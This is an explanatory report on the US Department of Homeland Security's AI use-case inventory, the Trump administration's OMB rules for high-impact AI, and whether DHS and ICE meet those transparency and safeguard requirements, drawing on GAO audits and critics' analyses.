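# Do DHS and ICE meet federal AI transparency standards?

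## What is the DHS AI inventory, and why must it be published?

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border control, immigration enforcement and airport screening, publishes an annual inventory of the ways it uses artificial intelligence (AI). A presidential order and an act of Congress both require DHS to compile it. In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (October 21, 2026) charged that DHS and its deportation agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), "have failed to adhere to even the minimal transparency standards" that the Trump administration had set. Whether they are right depends on what DHS had to publish, whether the safeguards it reports exist, and how much an outsider can learn about a tool from a few lines in a spreadsheet.

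### DHS and its components

Congress created DHS in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, by bringing 22 existing agencies and offices into one department. Its agencies are called components. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects people and goods at airports, seaports and land crossings, and its Border Patrol patrols the border between those entry points. ICE works mainly inside the country. One of its branches, Enforcement and Removal Operations, arrests, detains and deports people who lack the right to stay. Another branch investigates crimes such as smuggling and child exploitation. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for residence, asylum and citizenship. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air passengers. The Coast Guard is also part of the department.

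Their uses of AI differ just as much. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, a review of the inventory DHS published in December 2024, describes a CBP system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles along the border. USCIS had ARGOS, a tool that searches public data for signs of fraud by companies enrolled in the government's electronic work-permit check. ICE had the "Hurricane Score", which estimated how likely a person was to abscond while under ICE supervision outside detention. TSA had a program that sorted travelers' questions for its human agents, and the Coast Guard had one that spotted people in distress in the water.

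The inventory covers both tools like the TSA program, whose mistakes delay travelers, and tools like the Hurricane Score, whose mistakes could put someone under closer supervision, and potentially closer surveillance, without good reason. But DHS has to answer questions about safeguards only for tools in full use that it judges to have a significant effect on people's rights or safety.

### What one entry contains

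Each entry in the inventory covers one AI use case, which is a particular use of AI by an agency. The same product can appear in more than one entry. For example, CBP and ICE each have an entry for Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records.

The form comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets AI rules for federal agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 23 fields that may apply to any use case. An agency gives the tool's name and component, the problem it should solve, its expected benefits and the kind of output it produces. The agency also states whether a vendor or its own staff built the tool, and names any vendor. Other fields cover the data behind the model, whether the tool involves personal information, and which demographic variables, if any, the model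 uses.

Two of the 23 fields determine what else the agency has to fill in. One is the use case's stage of development. A use case is in pre-deployment while the agency is building or buying it, a pilot while the agency is running a limited test of it, and deployed once it actively supports the agency's work. It is retired if it appeared in the previous year's inventory and the agency has since dropped it.

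The other is the impact category. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency can classify a use case as high-impact, not high-impact, or "presumed high-impact but determined not". The last applies when OMB treats a category of tools as high-impact by default, as it does many law enforcement uses, but the agency has concluded that the specific tool does not meet the definition.

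The inventory form has nine more fields for use cases that are both fully deployed and high-impact. OMB asks whether the agency tested the tool before deployment, completed an impact assessment, and obtained an independent review, and whether it monitors for harm, trains operators, has a fail-safe, and offers an appeal to people affected by the output. It also asks what the potential impacts are and how the agency consulted users and the public. The agency describes the potential impacts in its own words and answers the other eight questions by choosing from a menu. It can therefore correctly complete almost all of the safeguard section without publishing any test results or error rates.

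For example, FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) summarized ICE's entry for its "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool" in the inventory that DHS published in January 2026. The tool, which ICE began using that month, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates. ICE classed it as high-impact and reported that testing before deployment, the impact assessment, the independent review and the monitoring protocols were all still in progress. Readers could therefore learn from the entry that ICE was already scoring applicants with a tool it had not finished testing. The form did not require ICE to report how well the scores predicted anything.

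Other entries include more about a tool's origins. ICE named the data company Palantir as the vendor of a system that reviews and sorts incoming tips, and said the system runs on commercially available language models that had not been trained on agency data.

### Where the duty to publish comes from

Donald Trump created the inventories through Executive Order 13960, which he signed on December 3, 2020 (Federal Register, 2020). The order set out nine principles for trustworthy AI in government, including accuracy, regular monitoring and transparency. Section 5 gave the council of federal chief information officers 60 days to decide on a format. Each agency then had 180 days to prepare an inventory of its "non-classified and non-sensitive use cases", including planned ones, and had to do so again every year. After completing an inventory, the agency had 60 days to share it with other agencies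 and 120 days to publish it.

The inventory was meant to help agencies find AI that needed fixing, as well as to inform the public. Trump told agencies to list the AI they already had, check it against the order, and draw up plans to correct or retire any application that did not comply.

The order did not cover AI in defense and national security systems, AI inside common commercial products such as word processors, or research and development. Under its standard closing clause, nobody can go to court to enforce it. Agencies began publishing their first inventories in June 2022, according to Digital Government Hub's *2024 Federal Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases*.

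Congress wrote this duty into law in December 2022. Section 7225 of the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* instructs the director of OMB to require every agency head to prepare and maintain an inventory of current and planned AI use cases, share it with other agencies, and make it available to the public. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

Agencies must publish their inventories only "to the extent practicable", and they must follow the laws and policies that guard privacy and "sensitive law enforcement, national security, and other protected information". The second limit could in principle cover much of DHS's inventory, because law enforcement is the department's largest category of AI use. But Congress applied both limits only to sharing and publishing the inventory, not to preparing it. On a plain reading, DHS must list a sensitive ICE tool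 in its inventory even where it may withhold the entry from the public. The executive order is narrower, since its inventories never had to include sensitive uses.

OMB lets an agency withhold an entire use case if publishing it would conflict with the law, for instance with the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, OMB requires the agency to publish the remaining fields.

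The statutory duty in effect expires after five years. Section 7225 tells the director of OMB to impose the requirement within 60 days of enactment "and continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of federal AI requirements by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, dates the start of that period to February 23, 2023. The period would then end around February 2028. Section 7225 has no sunset clause like the one in the next section, which "shall cease to be effective" on a fixed date. But the instruction to OMB lapses, and without it Section 7225 puts no direct obligation on DHS.

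The executive order has no end date, but a president can revoke it at any time, as Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. OMB can also replace its own rules, as it did in April 2025, when memorandum M-25-21 replaced a Biden-era one that was about a year old. The yearly inventory survived both changes. Unless Congress renews the requirement before early 2028, the White House will decide whether the inventory continues after that.

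### How large the inventory is

The early inventories were short and not very reliable. GAO reported in December 2023 that inventories across the government contained incomplete and inaccurate data. At DHS, GAO looked at the two cybersecurity entries in the inventory and found that one was not AI. The department had no process for verifying that the systems it listed were AI.

DHS's 2023 inventory listed 67 use cases. Its December 2024 inventory listed 158 active ones, by Just Security's count. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* gives 198 for 2024, which probably includes entries DHS no longer counted as active. DHS revised the inventory in July 2025, according to GovWin IQ's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding*. The revision seems to have changed the total very little, since FedScoop reported that active use cases grew by nearly 37%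 between July 2025 and January 2026, which implies about 150 in July.

The dispute centers on the inventory DHS posted on January 28, 2026, the last day OMB allowed. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) puts the total at 238 use cases. FedScoop's figures for active use cases add up to 205: 51 high-impact, 108 not high-impact, and 46 presumed high-impact but then determined not to be.

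Retired tools are the most likely explanation for the gap of 33. OMB requires an agency to list a retired use case in the inventory once more after the year in which it was operational, so the full spreadsheet would include tools that DHS had already stopped using. If so, Nextgov's description of all 238 as "being deployed" is too strong. "Active" is also imprecise, because it includes pilots and tools still in development. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) independently supports 238 as the total number of entries. It reports that 86 DHS use cases, or 36% of the department's inventory, supported law enforcement. That percentage matches a total of 238; with a total of 205, it would be 42%.

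Nextgov's counts by component, with the figures for the rest of DHS worked out by subtraction, are as follows.

| Component | All entries, January 2026 | Share of DHS total | Law enforcement entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBP | 83 | 35% | 49 |
| ICE | 51 | 21% | 29 |
| Rest of DHS | 104 | 44% | 8 |
| Total | 238 | 100% | 86 |

CBP and ICE account for over half of the inventory and nine in ten of its law enforcement entries. DHS classed 35 of those 86 law enforcement entries as high-impact. ICE has 51 entries in total and, coincidentally, the whole department has 51 active high-impact entries. ICE's list also includes office software, such as a Palantir assistant that helps programmers write and debug code.

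ICE's inventory grew fastest. FedScoop found that ICE added 25 use cases after the July 2025 revision, nearly doubling its total. But a new entry may describe a tool already in use. Mobile Fortify was among the additions, and DHS says its agents had been using the app since May 2025. Across the government, Brookings attributes part of the rise in reported use cases to clearer instructions from OMB and part to real expansion. It also warns that agencies report on themselves and that some offices are unsure what to include. DHS's total rose from 67 to 158 in a year when OMB had just tightened the reporting rules, so better reporting probably explains much of the increase.

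The totals also leave out much everyday office AI. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively instead of giving each instance its own entry, provided the use is not high-impact. These uses include drafting documents, summarizing reports, transcribing meetings and unlocking a phone with one's face.

DHS changed the January 2026 inventory again in mid-2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) dates the update to June 12, while FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported its posting in mid-July. DHS marked four more use cases as retired, among them the Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since February 2019, and the résumé screener, which had lasted less than six months. It deleted the entry for TSA's question-sorting program without giving a reason.

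## What do the Trump administration's rules require of an agency?

Whether DHS meets the administration's standards depends mainly on M-25-21, a memorandum that OMB director Russell Vought signed on April 3, 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. An agency must determine whether the rules cover a use of AI and, if so, whether that use is high-impact. A high-impact use needs seven safeguards, which OMB calls minimum risk management practices. Certain pilots are exempt, and the agency's chief AI officer, who oversees its high-impact AI and maintains its AI inventory, can waive individual practices. Agencies had to stop using any high-impact tool that still lacked a required practice on April 3, 2026.

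### Which tools the rules cover

OMB's memo M-25-21 covers AI that an agency builds, buys or uses, and AI that others develop or run on its behalf. A system can count as AI no matter how simple it is, and even if a person checks everything it produces, but software that only follows human-written rules does not count. The memo would therefore cover a model that learned from past cases to predict who will overstay a visa, but not a program that flags expired visas by comparing two dates.

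The rules apply only to the AI feature of a computer system, not to the rest of the system. They do not apply to AI inside a national security system, to most research, or to an agency's study of an AI product that it is investigating. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. DHS's intelligence office is in this group, but ICE and CBP are not. The rules therefore apply to most of the tools in dispute, and the argument is about whether those tools are high-impact.

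### When a tool is high-impact

The effects that make AI high-impact fall into six areas: civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; access to education, housing, credit, employment and other programs; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; and strategic assets, including classified information.

Whether AI counts as high-impact depends largely on whether its output is "a principal basis" for a decision, a phrase that OMB does not define. Suppose an ICE officer uses a face-matching app to decide whom to detain. The app can be high-impact even though the officer makes the decision, because human oversight does not exempt it. But ICE could argue that the officer relied mainly on other evidence, such as documents or an interview. OMB accepts in a footnote that AI can contribute to a sensitive decision without being a principal basis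 for it. Outsiders cannot easily check such an argument because it depends on how officers use the app.

OMB leaves less room for these arguments in 15 categories of use, which it presumes to be high-impact. Three of them matter most for DHS:

- In law enforcement, the list covers risk assessments of individuals, identifying suspects, forecasting crime, tracking private vehicles over time in public, biometric identification (by face, iris, fingerprint or gait, for example), reconstructing faces from genetic information, monitoring social media, digital forensics, cyber intrusions, tracking people's location, and detecting weapons or violence. It also covers decisions on bail, sentencing, parole and similar matters.
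- In immigration, it covers preparing or deciding risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek temporary or permanent access to the United States, including assessments related to asylum, detention and permission to travel.
- It also covers any use of biometrics to pick out one person among many in a publicly accessible space.

Other categories that apply to DHS include controlling access to government buildings, detecting fraud against government services, hiring for federal jobs, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision.

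The immigration category was wider in the Biden administration's memorandum M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It also included border access through biometrics, location monitoring for immigration purposes, and forecasts of migration. Some of these uses are still on the list under law enforcement. For example, tracking a person who faces deportation almost certainly counts as location monitoring "in law enforcement contexts". Forecasts of migration are no longer on the list.

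OMB also changed what triggers the presumption. Under M-24-10, AI only had to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. Under M-25-21, it has to serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action. OMB probably meant for a listed task to raise the presumption by itself, because it requires an agency to document in writing any finding that a tool in a listed category is not high-impact, and the inventory form has a separate answer for such tools. A literal reading would make the list nearly useless, because a tool would have to pass most of the main test before the presumption could apply.

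An "appropriate agency official" makes that finding and notifies the chief AI officer in writing, but does not need the officer's approval. The chief AI officer can overturn the finding at any time and must give it to OMB on request. M-24-10 was stricter. Only the chief AI officer could make the finding, and only after a risk assessment of the specific system and its context. The officer then had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

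Agencies can read the high-impact categories narrowly. Federal hiring is one of them, and ICE classified its résumé screener as high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, said that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If agencies adopt that view, a tool like ICE's could be exempt from all seven minimum practices.

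### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use, OMB requires the following:

1. The agency tests the AI before deploying it and prepares plans to reduce the risks. The tests should reflect the results it expects in the real world. If the agency cannot see the model, its code or its data, it has to test from outside, for instance by sending the system queries and checking the answers.
2. The agency completes an AI impact assessment before deployment and updates it periodically.
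3. The agency monitors the tool in use, with tests and periodic human review "where feasible". It looks for worsening performance, security problems and possible violations of privacy or civil rights law.
4. The agency trains the people who operate the tool to interpret its output and manage its risks. The training has to be specific to the tool, and the agency has to repeat it.
5. The agency provides suitable human oversight and accountability and, when practicable, a fail-safe against significant harm. OMB accepts that some safety mechanisms have to act too quickly for a person to approve each step.
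6. People affected by an AI-enabled decision get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The agency can adapt an appeals process that it already has.
7. The agency gives users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate, and takes that feedback into account. OMB suggests hearings and usability tests, but also mentions a simple comment sheet.

The impact assessment has seven parts. The agency states the tool's purpose and expected benefit, compared with how it does the job now. It judges whether the data and the model suit that purpose, and describes any information in the data about groups that discrimination law protects. It documents the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and how it plans to reduce the harmful ones. It sets a schedule for reassessment and adds up the costs and savings. Someone in the agency who did not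 help develop the tool reviews the assessment and points out gaps. A named official signs to accept the risk.

For a face-matching app, the agency would have to explain what the app adds to checking documents, whether the stored photographs are good enough, and how a wrong match could affect someone's liberty. This assessment could be very informative, but its reviewer works for the same agency and has no veto. OMB requires only that the official who accepts the risk receive the reviewer's comments.

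None of the practices sets a level of performance that AI must meet, such as a maximum error rate for face recognition or a minimum accuracy for a risk score. OMB tells agencies to stop using AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible", but the agency decides when that is so. If two agencies found the same error rate in the same tool, one could therefore keep using it and the other could drop it without either breaking the rules.

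### Waivers and pilots

A chief AI officer can waive one or more practices for a specific tool if following them would leave people's safety or rights in greater danger on balance, or if it would be "an unacceptable impediment" to essential agency work. For instance, CBP might seek a waiver from public consultation on a tool for finding smugglers if the consultation would show smugglers how to avoid it. The chief AI officer must personally make the decision in writing, base it on a risk assessment of that system in its context, and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. OMB must receive the justification and evidence within 30 days.

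The Biden administration's memo, M-24-10, allowed waivers on the same two grounds as the Trump administration's rules, in the same words. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, is therefore mistaken in describing the "unacceptable impediment" ground as more permissive than the Biden standard. The Trump administration's rules are looser because they exempt pilots, an exemption the analysis correctly identifies as new.

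A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it meets four conditions:

- It is limited in scale and duration.
- The chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- People who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice, when this is possible.
- The agency still applies the minimum practices where practicable.

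OMB gives no number for "limited", so the agency largely decides how long and how large a pilot is. The opt-out is unlikely to help anyone ICE is trying to identify or arrest, since ICE can say that offering a choice was not possible. The word "pilot" in an inventory entry does not show that the tool qualifies for the exemption, and the inventory form has no field for the chief AI officer's certification.

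### The April 3, 2026 deadline

Agencies had 365 days from the date of M-25-21 to document that they had put the minimum practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". OMB does not explain what "safely" involves or how quickly the agency must act.

M-25-21 gave agencies a new deadline for AI tools already in use. M-24-10 had required agencies to comply by December 1, 2024 or stop using the AI, although OMB could grant an extension of up to a year. The Biden-era practices were therefore binding for only four months before M-25-21 replaced them.

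Agencies' obligations between April 2025 and April 2026 are less clear. OMB requires tests and an impact assessment before an agency deploys a high-impact tool, which suggests that agencies should not have started using new ones without them. But OMB also gave agencies the full year to document these practices. ICE's early use of its résumé screener seems to conflict with the requirement to test before deployment, but until April 3, 2026, ICE could reply that the deadline had not passed.

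### What an agency has to publish

An agency can meet all of these requirements without publishing most of the paperwork. M-25-21 and OMB's guidance for the 2025 inventory divide that paperwork as follows.

| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | OMB and the public, except for withheld material | Yearly; for 2025, OMB by December 22, 2025 and the public by January 28, 2026 |
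| Plan for complying with M-25-21 | OMB and the public | Within 180 days, then every two years until 2036 |
| Summary of each waiver, with its justification | The public | By April 3, 2026 |
| Summary of each "determination", with its justification | The public | By April 3, 2026 |
| Proof that the minimum practices are in place | OMB, in the inventory, in reviews or on request | From April 3, 2026 |
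| Impact assessments and test results | Officials in the agency | Before deployment |
| Certification of a pilot | Officials in the agency | Before the pilot |

The inventory's nine safeguard fields apply only to deployed, high-impact tools. An agency can leave them blank for a high-impact tool that is being piloted or developed, and for any tool in a category presumed to be high-impact that the agency has found is not. If an agency wrongly decides a tool is not high-impact, it can skip the safeguards, and readers of the inventory will not see that they are missing. For the other 23 fields, OMB states only that requirements depend on how mature and risky the use is.

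An agency may not use bulk reporting of common office uses to hide a high-impact tool, but it can withhold the tool's entry. OMB forbids withholding an entry merely because the public does not use the tool, or in order to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment. The public has to trust that the agency has followed these limits. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to justify withholding a use case and to publish aggregate figures on the ones they withheld. The 2025 guidance requires public totals only for withheld tools that have waivers, so readers cannot tell how many other tools DHS has withheld unless it volunteers the number.

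The inventory also came out before the safeguards were due. According to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*, OMB first planned for agencies to submit their inventories by November 4, 2025 and publish them by December 2. The November date fell during a government shutdown, as FedScoop later noted, and OMB's final guidance moved publication to January 28. That was nine weeks before the April deadline, so an agency could properly report in January that a safeguard was still in progress. OMB told agencies to update their inventories afterwards, "as appropriate", to reflect compliance with the April deadline, but it did not set a date for the update.

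### Must an agency explain why a tool is not high-impact?

M-25-21 requires each agency to publish a summary of "each individual determination and waiver", along with its justification. The meaning of "waiver" is clear, but OMB uses "determination" in several ways. It can mean a finding that a tool in a category presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact, a finding that a tool is high-impact (a "high-impact determination"), or the "written determination" behind a waiver.

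The last meaning does not fit the publication rule. If a determination were only the paperwork for a waiver, OMB would have had no reason to list the two separately, or to tell agencies to state publicly if they have no active "determinations or waivers". The other two meanings lead to the same result for exempted tools. If "determination" covers every decision about whether a tool is high-impact, it includes decisions that a tool is not high-impact.

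The history of the sentence supports this reading. In M-24-10, OMB required agencies to publish a summary of "each individual determination and waiver, as well its justification", and tied "determination" to the section on finding that a presumed tool does not meet the definition. In its 2024 reporting guidance, OMB also told agencies to publish their full lists of such determinations. The sentence in M-25-21 is almost the same, down to the missing word after "as well". OMB evidently copied it, and there is no sign that it meant to change what "determination" covered. *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a summary of the 2025 rules by the law firm Hunton, also says that agencies must publicly report "risk determinations and waivers".

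The main evidence on the other side is that M-25-21 promised detailed instructions for the summaries, but the 2025 OMB reporting guidance that followed gives them only for waivers. The inventory form also lets an agency answer that a tool is "presumed high-impact but determined not", and OMB's list of fields includes none for the reasons. An agency that followed only the guidance could believe it had nothing more to publish.

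That might excuse some confusion, but the guidance does not cancel the requirement in M-25-21. The table of deadlines at the end of the memorandum lists public reporting of "determinations and waivers" as due within 365 days. The better reading is that, from April 3, 2026, an agency must publish its reasons for each presumed high-impact tool it exempts, unless law or government-wide policy prevents it. DHS could not avoid this by stating that it had no determinations, because its January 2026 inventory included 46 such tools.

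### What changed from the Biden rules

Much of M-25-21 comes from M-24-10. The earlier memorandum had separate classes for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, with extra practices for the rights-impacting class. OMB merged the two classes into "high-impact" AI and kept most of the practices they shared.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment, testing, monitoring and training | Required | Required |
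| Independent review | Required, inside the agency | Required, inside the agency |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No explicit requirement |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI, where the law allows | Not required |
| Opting out in favor of a human | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable, with exceptions | Required only in exempt pilots, when possible |
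| Human review and appeal | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Weighing benefits against risks | Agency should not use AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Assessment covers both; an official accepts the risk |

The most important requirement that OMB dropped was the explicit duty to test for disparities between demographic groups. Under M-24-10, an agency had to check whether a rights-impacting tool used protected characteristics such as race or age, or data that could stand in for them. It then had to test whether the tool performed significantly worse for some groups in real-world conditions. An agency with a face recognition tool, for example, would have had to compare error rates across racial groups. If the differences led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, the agency had to reduce them. If it could not adequately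 reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI to make decisions.

M-25-21 keeps some of this. Agencies must describe data about protected groups and any plans to prevent unlawful discrimination in the impact assessment, and they must monitor for violations of civil rights law. It would be hard to do this well without comparing error rates between groups, but agencies no longer have to make that comparison, and the inventory form no longer includes a question about it. FedScoop linked the question's removal to the administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion policies.

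The loss of individual notice also weakens the right of appeal, because a person who does not know that an algorithm flagged them has little reason to ask for a human review of its output. The opt-out would probably have mattered less at DHS, because M-24-10 did not require one for AI used solely in criminal investigations or to detect fraud. That exception would not have covered all of ICE's deportation work, much of which is civil, but an agency could still have argued that an opt-out was impracticable.

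The new inventory form is better in a few ways. FedScoop reported that OMB added fields for the vendor's name, the problem the AI is meant to solve, and links to published privacy assessments.

### Why the administration wanted fewer requirements, and why critics object

Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, traces M-25-21 to Executive Order 14179, which Trump issued on January 23, 2025, three days after returning to office. In it, he told OMB to bring M-24-10 into line with a policy of American dominance in AI. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy* quotes a White House official making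 a similar point about "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions".

This argument has some merit. Langevin, though critical of M-25-21, writes that agencies and vendors were finding the growing body of AI guidance difficult to navigate. She also cites a 2023 study that found agencies had verifiably carried out fewer than 40 percent of the actions that federal AI rules required, and that nearly half had failed to publish inventories. Safeguards do little good if agencies ignore them. But the study came before M-24-10, so it cannot show whether the stricter practices would have worked.

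The case for cutting paperwork is also weaker for high-impact AI than for AI in general. Under both administrations, the minimum practices applied only to tools with serious effects on rights or safety. Removing some of these practices mainly reduced the work needed to deploy tools that can affect whether someone gets a benefit, a job or a visa, or is detained. It did not speed up the use of AI for drafting memos or scheduling meetings.

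Critics call the remaining standard minimal partly because agencies have so much discretion in applying it. An agency decides what counts as a principal basis, how well a tool has to perform, and when an appeal or public feedback is appropriate. Langevin expects agencies to use this discretion unevenly, with weaker protection where staff and money are short. The standard also has gaps in what it covers. GAO (2026) found that, as of January 2026, OMB's government-wide guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified in the use of AI, so an agency could follow the guidance closely and still leave serious privacy problems unsolved.

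Limited capacity is a less plausible excuse for DHS than for a small agency. Langevin counts DHS among the better-equipped agencies, with a central structure for governing AI and internal reviews for high-risk systems.

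## What did the October 2026 analysis find, and does the government's auditor disagree?

In October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford accused DHS and ICE of failing to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. Eight months earlier, according to EconoTimes, GAO had found that the January 2026 inventory contained the required information. The two positions mostly do not conflict. GAO checked whether DHS had supplied the required information. The analysts, as EconoTimes summarized them, object that the public cannot use that information to judge the risks and effects of specific tools. They would contradict GAO only if they claimed that the January inventory omitted required information. Several of DHS's publication deadlines fell in April, after GAO's check.

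### The charge

Levinson-Waldman and Stafford published their analysis on October 21 in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security. Its title refers to the limits of federal transparency law, so they seem to criticize both DHS for not meeting the standards and the law for requiring too little. The standards are M-25-21 and the reporting guidance that OMB issued under it.

These complaints need different evidence and different remedies. If ICE left a required field blank, OMB could tell ICE to fill it in. If ICE answered every question and readers still cannot tell how often a face match is wrong, OMB would have to change the questions. The second complaint is easy to support because the inventory form has no field for test results or error rates. But to prove that DHS "failed to adhere" to the standards, a critic has to cite a specific requirement and identify what DHS did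 not publish.

Levinson-Waldman had already criticized ICE in *A Realignment for Homeland Security Investigations* (2023), a Brennan Center for Justice report on the ICE branch that investigates crimes. She argued that the branch claimed to focus on major transnational crime but spent its time on routine immigration enforcement, and she called on Congress and DHS to rein in its surveillance.

Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* had reached similar conclusions about the inventory in January 2026. It described a "two-track approach" in which DHS disclosed low-risk office tools plainly but gave only minimal information about high-impact tools for identification, surveillance and enforcement. It also criticized DHS for scattering these tools across its components' entries without describing how they work together. For example, ICE officers use Mobile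 Fortify, but CBP runs the systems that do the matching. Even if both agencies complete their own entries, readers have to work out the connection themselves.

Just Security had been more positive about the previous inventory, from December 2024, which DHS compiled under the stricter Biden-era rules. Its review called it "a significant achievement" that DHS had provided information on all 158 of its active use cases, and credited DHS with clearing up inconsistencies in the 2023 version and publishing several technical metrics.

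### What GAO had asked DHS to fix

GAO's February 2026 finding probably came from its follow-up to its December 2023 audit of federal AI inventories. EconoTimes does not name the GAO document, but the finding closely matches a recommendation from that audit.

GAO (2023) compared the inventories of 20 agencies with instructions from the council of federal chief information officers. For each use of AI, the council asked for at least identifying information, a contact, a summary, the stage of development, and whether the agency could release the entry to the public. Only five agencies provided all of this for every use. The other 15 had gaps or mistakes. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development.

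GAO originally objected more to wrong information in DHS's inventory than to missing information. The inventory had only 21 entries at the time, all of them public, and DHS was not among the 13 agencies that had left out required elements. But DHS gave stages of development that were not on the council's list, included research projects that the instructions excluded, and listed some tools that it later decided were not AI.

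GAO recommended that DHS update the inventory "to include all the required information, at minimum", and make sure the data followed the instructions. DHS agreed and sent GAO its 2023 inventory in March 2024, but GAO found that gaps remained. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025), a July 28 letter to DHS, still listed the recommendation as open. DHS had by then published the inventory that Just Security praised. GAO gave no reason in the letter for keeping the recommendation open, so it may not have finished assessing that version.

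### What the February finding covers

If GAO was following up on this recommendation, it would have checked the January 2026 entries against OMB's instructions to see whether DHS had filled in the fields that apply to each tool, and perhaps whether it had used the permitted answers. Passing that check is a real improvement, especially since the inventory had grown from 21 entries to 238 and OMB's form had become much longer. It also puts DHS well ahead of the Small Business Administration (SBA), which did not publish an inventory until March 2026. GAO (2026) found that SBA had not consistently met the reporting requirements, and that its officials could not work out why they had not published one sooner.

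But an entry can contain all the required information even if the safeguards do not exist. ICE reported in January that it had not finished testing its résumé screener, and OMB allowed that answer at the time. GAO could therefore count the entry as complete even though ICE was already scoring job applicants with the tool.

GAO made a separate recommendation more closely related to safeguards. In its 2023 audit, it told DHS to plan how to bring each AI application into line with Trump's 2020 executive order or retire it. DHS expected to finish by January 31, 2025, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in July. The February finding, as EconoTimes reported it, does not address this recommendation.

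Someone checking only for required information probably also accepts the agency's own classification of each tool. ICE's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* (ELITE), which extracts addresses from records such as warrants, is in a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but DHS determined that ELITE is not. ICE can therefore leave the nine safeguard fields blank. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that DHS avoids stricter classifications by pointing to the people who review a tool's output, and calls that defense a fallacy. Even if she is right, someone looking only for missing answers would find nothing wrong with the ELITE entry.

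GAO has looked separately at whether DHS's entries are accurate. In February 2024, after finding that one of the inventory's two cybersecurity tools was not AI, it recommended that DHS verify what its components submit. GAO closed that recommendation after DHS wrote new guidance in October 2024. The guidance makes an inventory manager in each component responsible for accuracy, and that manager consults people who know how each tool works. A department-wide inventory lead then reviews the submissions.

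This counts in DHS's favor, because its earlier review process did not confirm whether the tools it listed were AI. However, in explaining why it closed the recommendation, GAO cites only the written guidance and does not mention any new test of whether the entries were correct.

GAO also cannot find tools missing from the inventory by checking only the entries that are there. Its 2026 audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was broader. GAO reviewed both the internal and public IRS inventories, and checked the information in the inventory and how the agency managed it against law, policy and leading practices. It recommended a quality assurance process for entries and clearer internal communication so that staff would report every use. The same audit at DHS would test the inventory much better than the February check did. EconoTimes notes that DHS's inspector general had earlier found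 66 uses on the department's internal list that DHS had excluded from public reporting without formal justification.

### Complete entries and informative ones

GAO's February 2024 audit also illustrates what a more informative entry could contain. Besides checking the inventory, GAO studied in detail a tool that detects personal information in cyber threat reports so that DHS's cybersecurity agency does not share it unnecessarily. GAO compared the agency's management of the tool with 11 practices for responsible AI. The agency fully followed four and followed five others to varying degrees. The agency had not documented the sources of the data used to develop the tool or assessed whether the data was reliable.

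The agency had corrected both problems by January 2025. It had also set up a dashboard that shows how many pieces of personal information the tool detects, how often it makes false detections, and how long it takes to share the report after a detection. DHS can therefore measure the performance of at least some of its AI.

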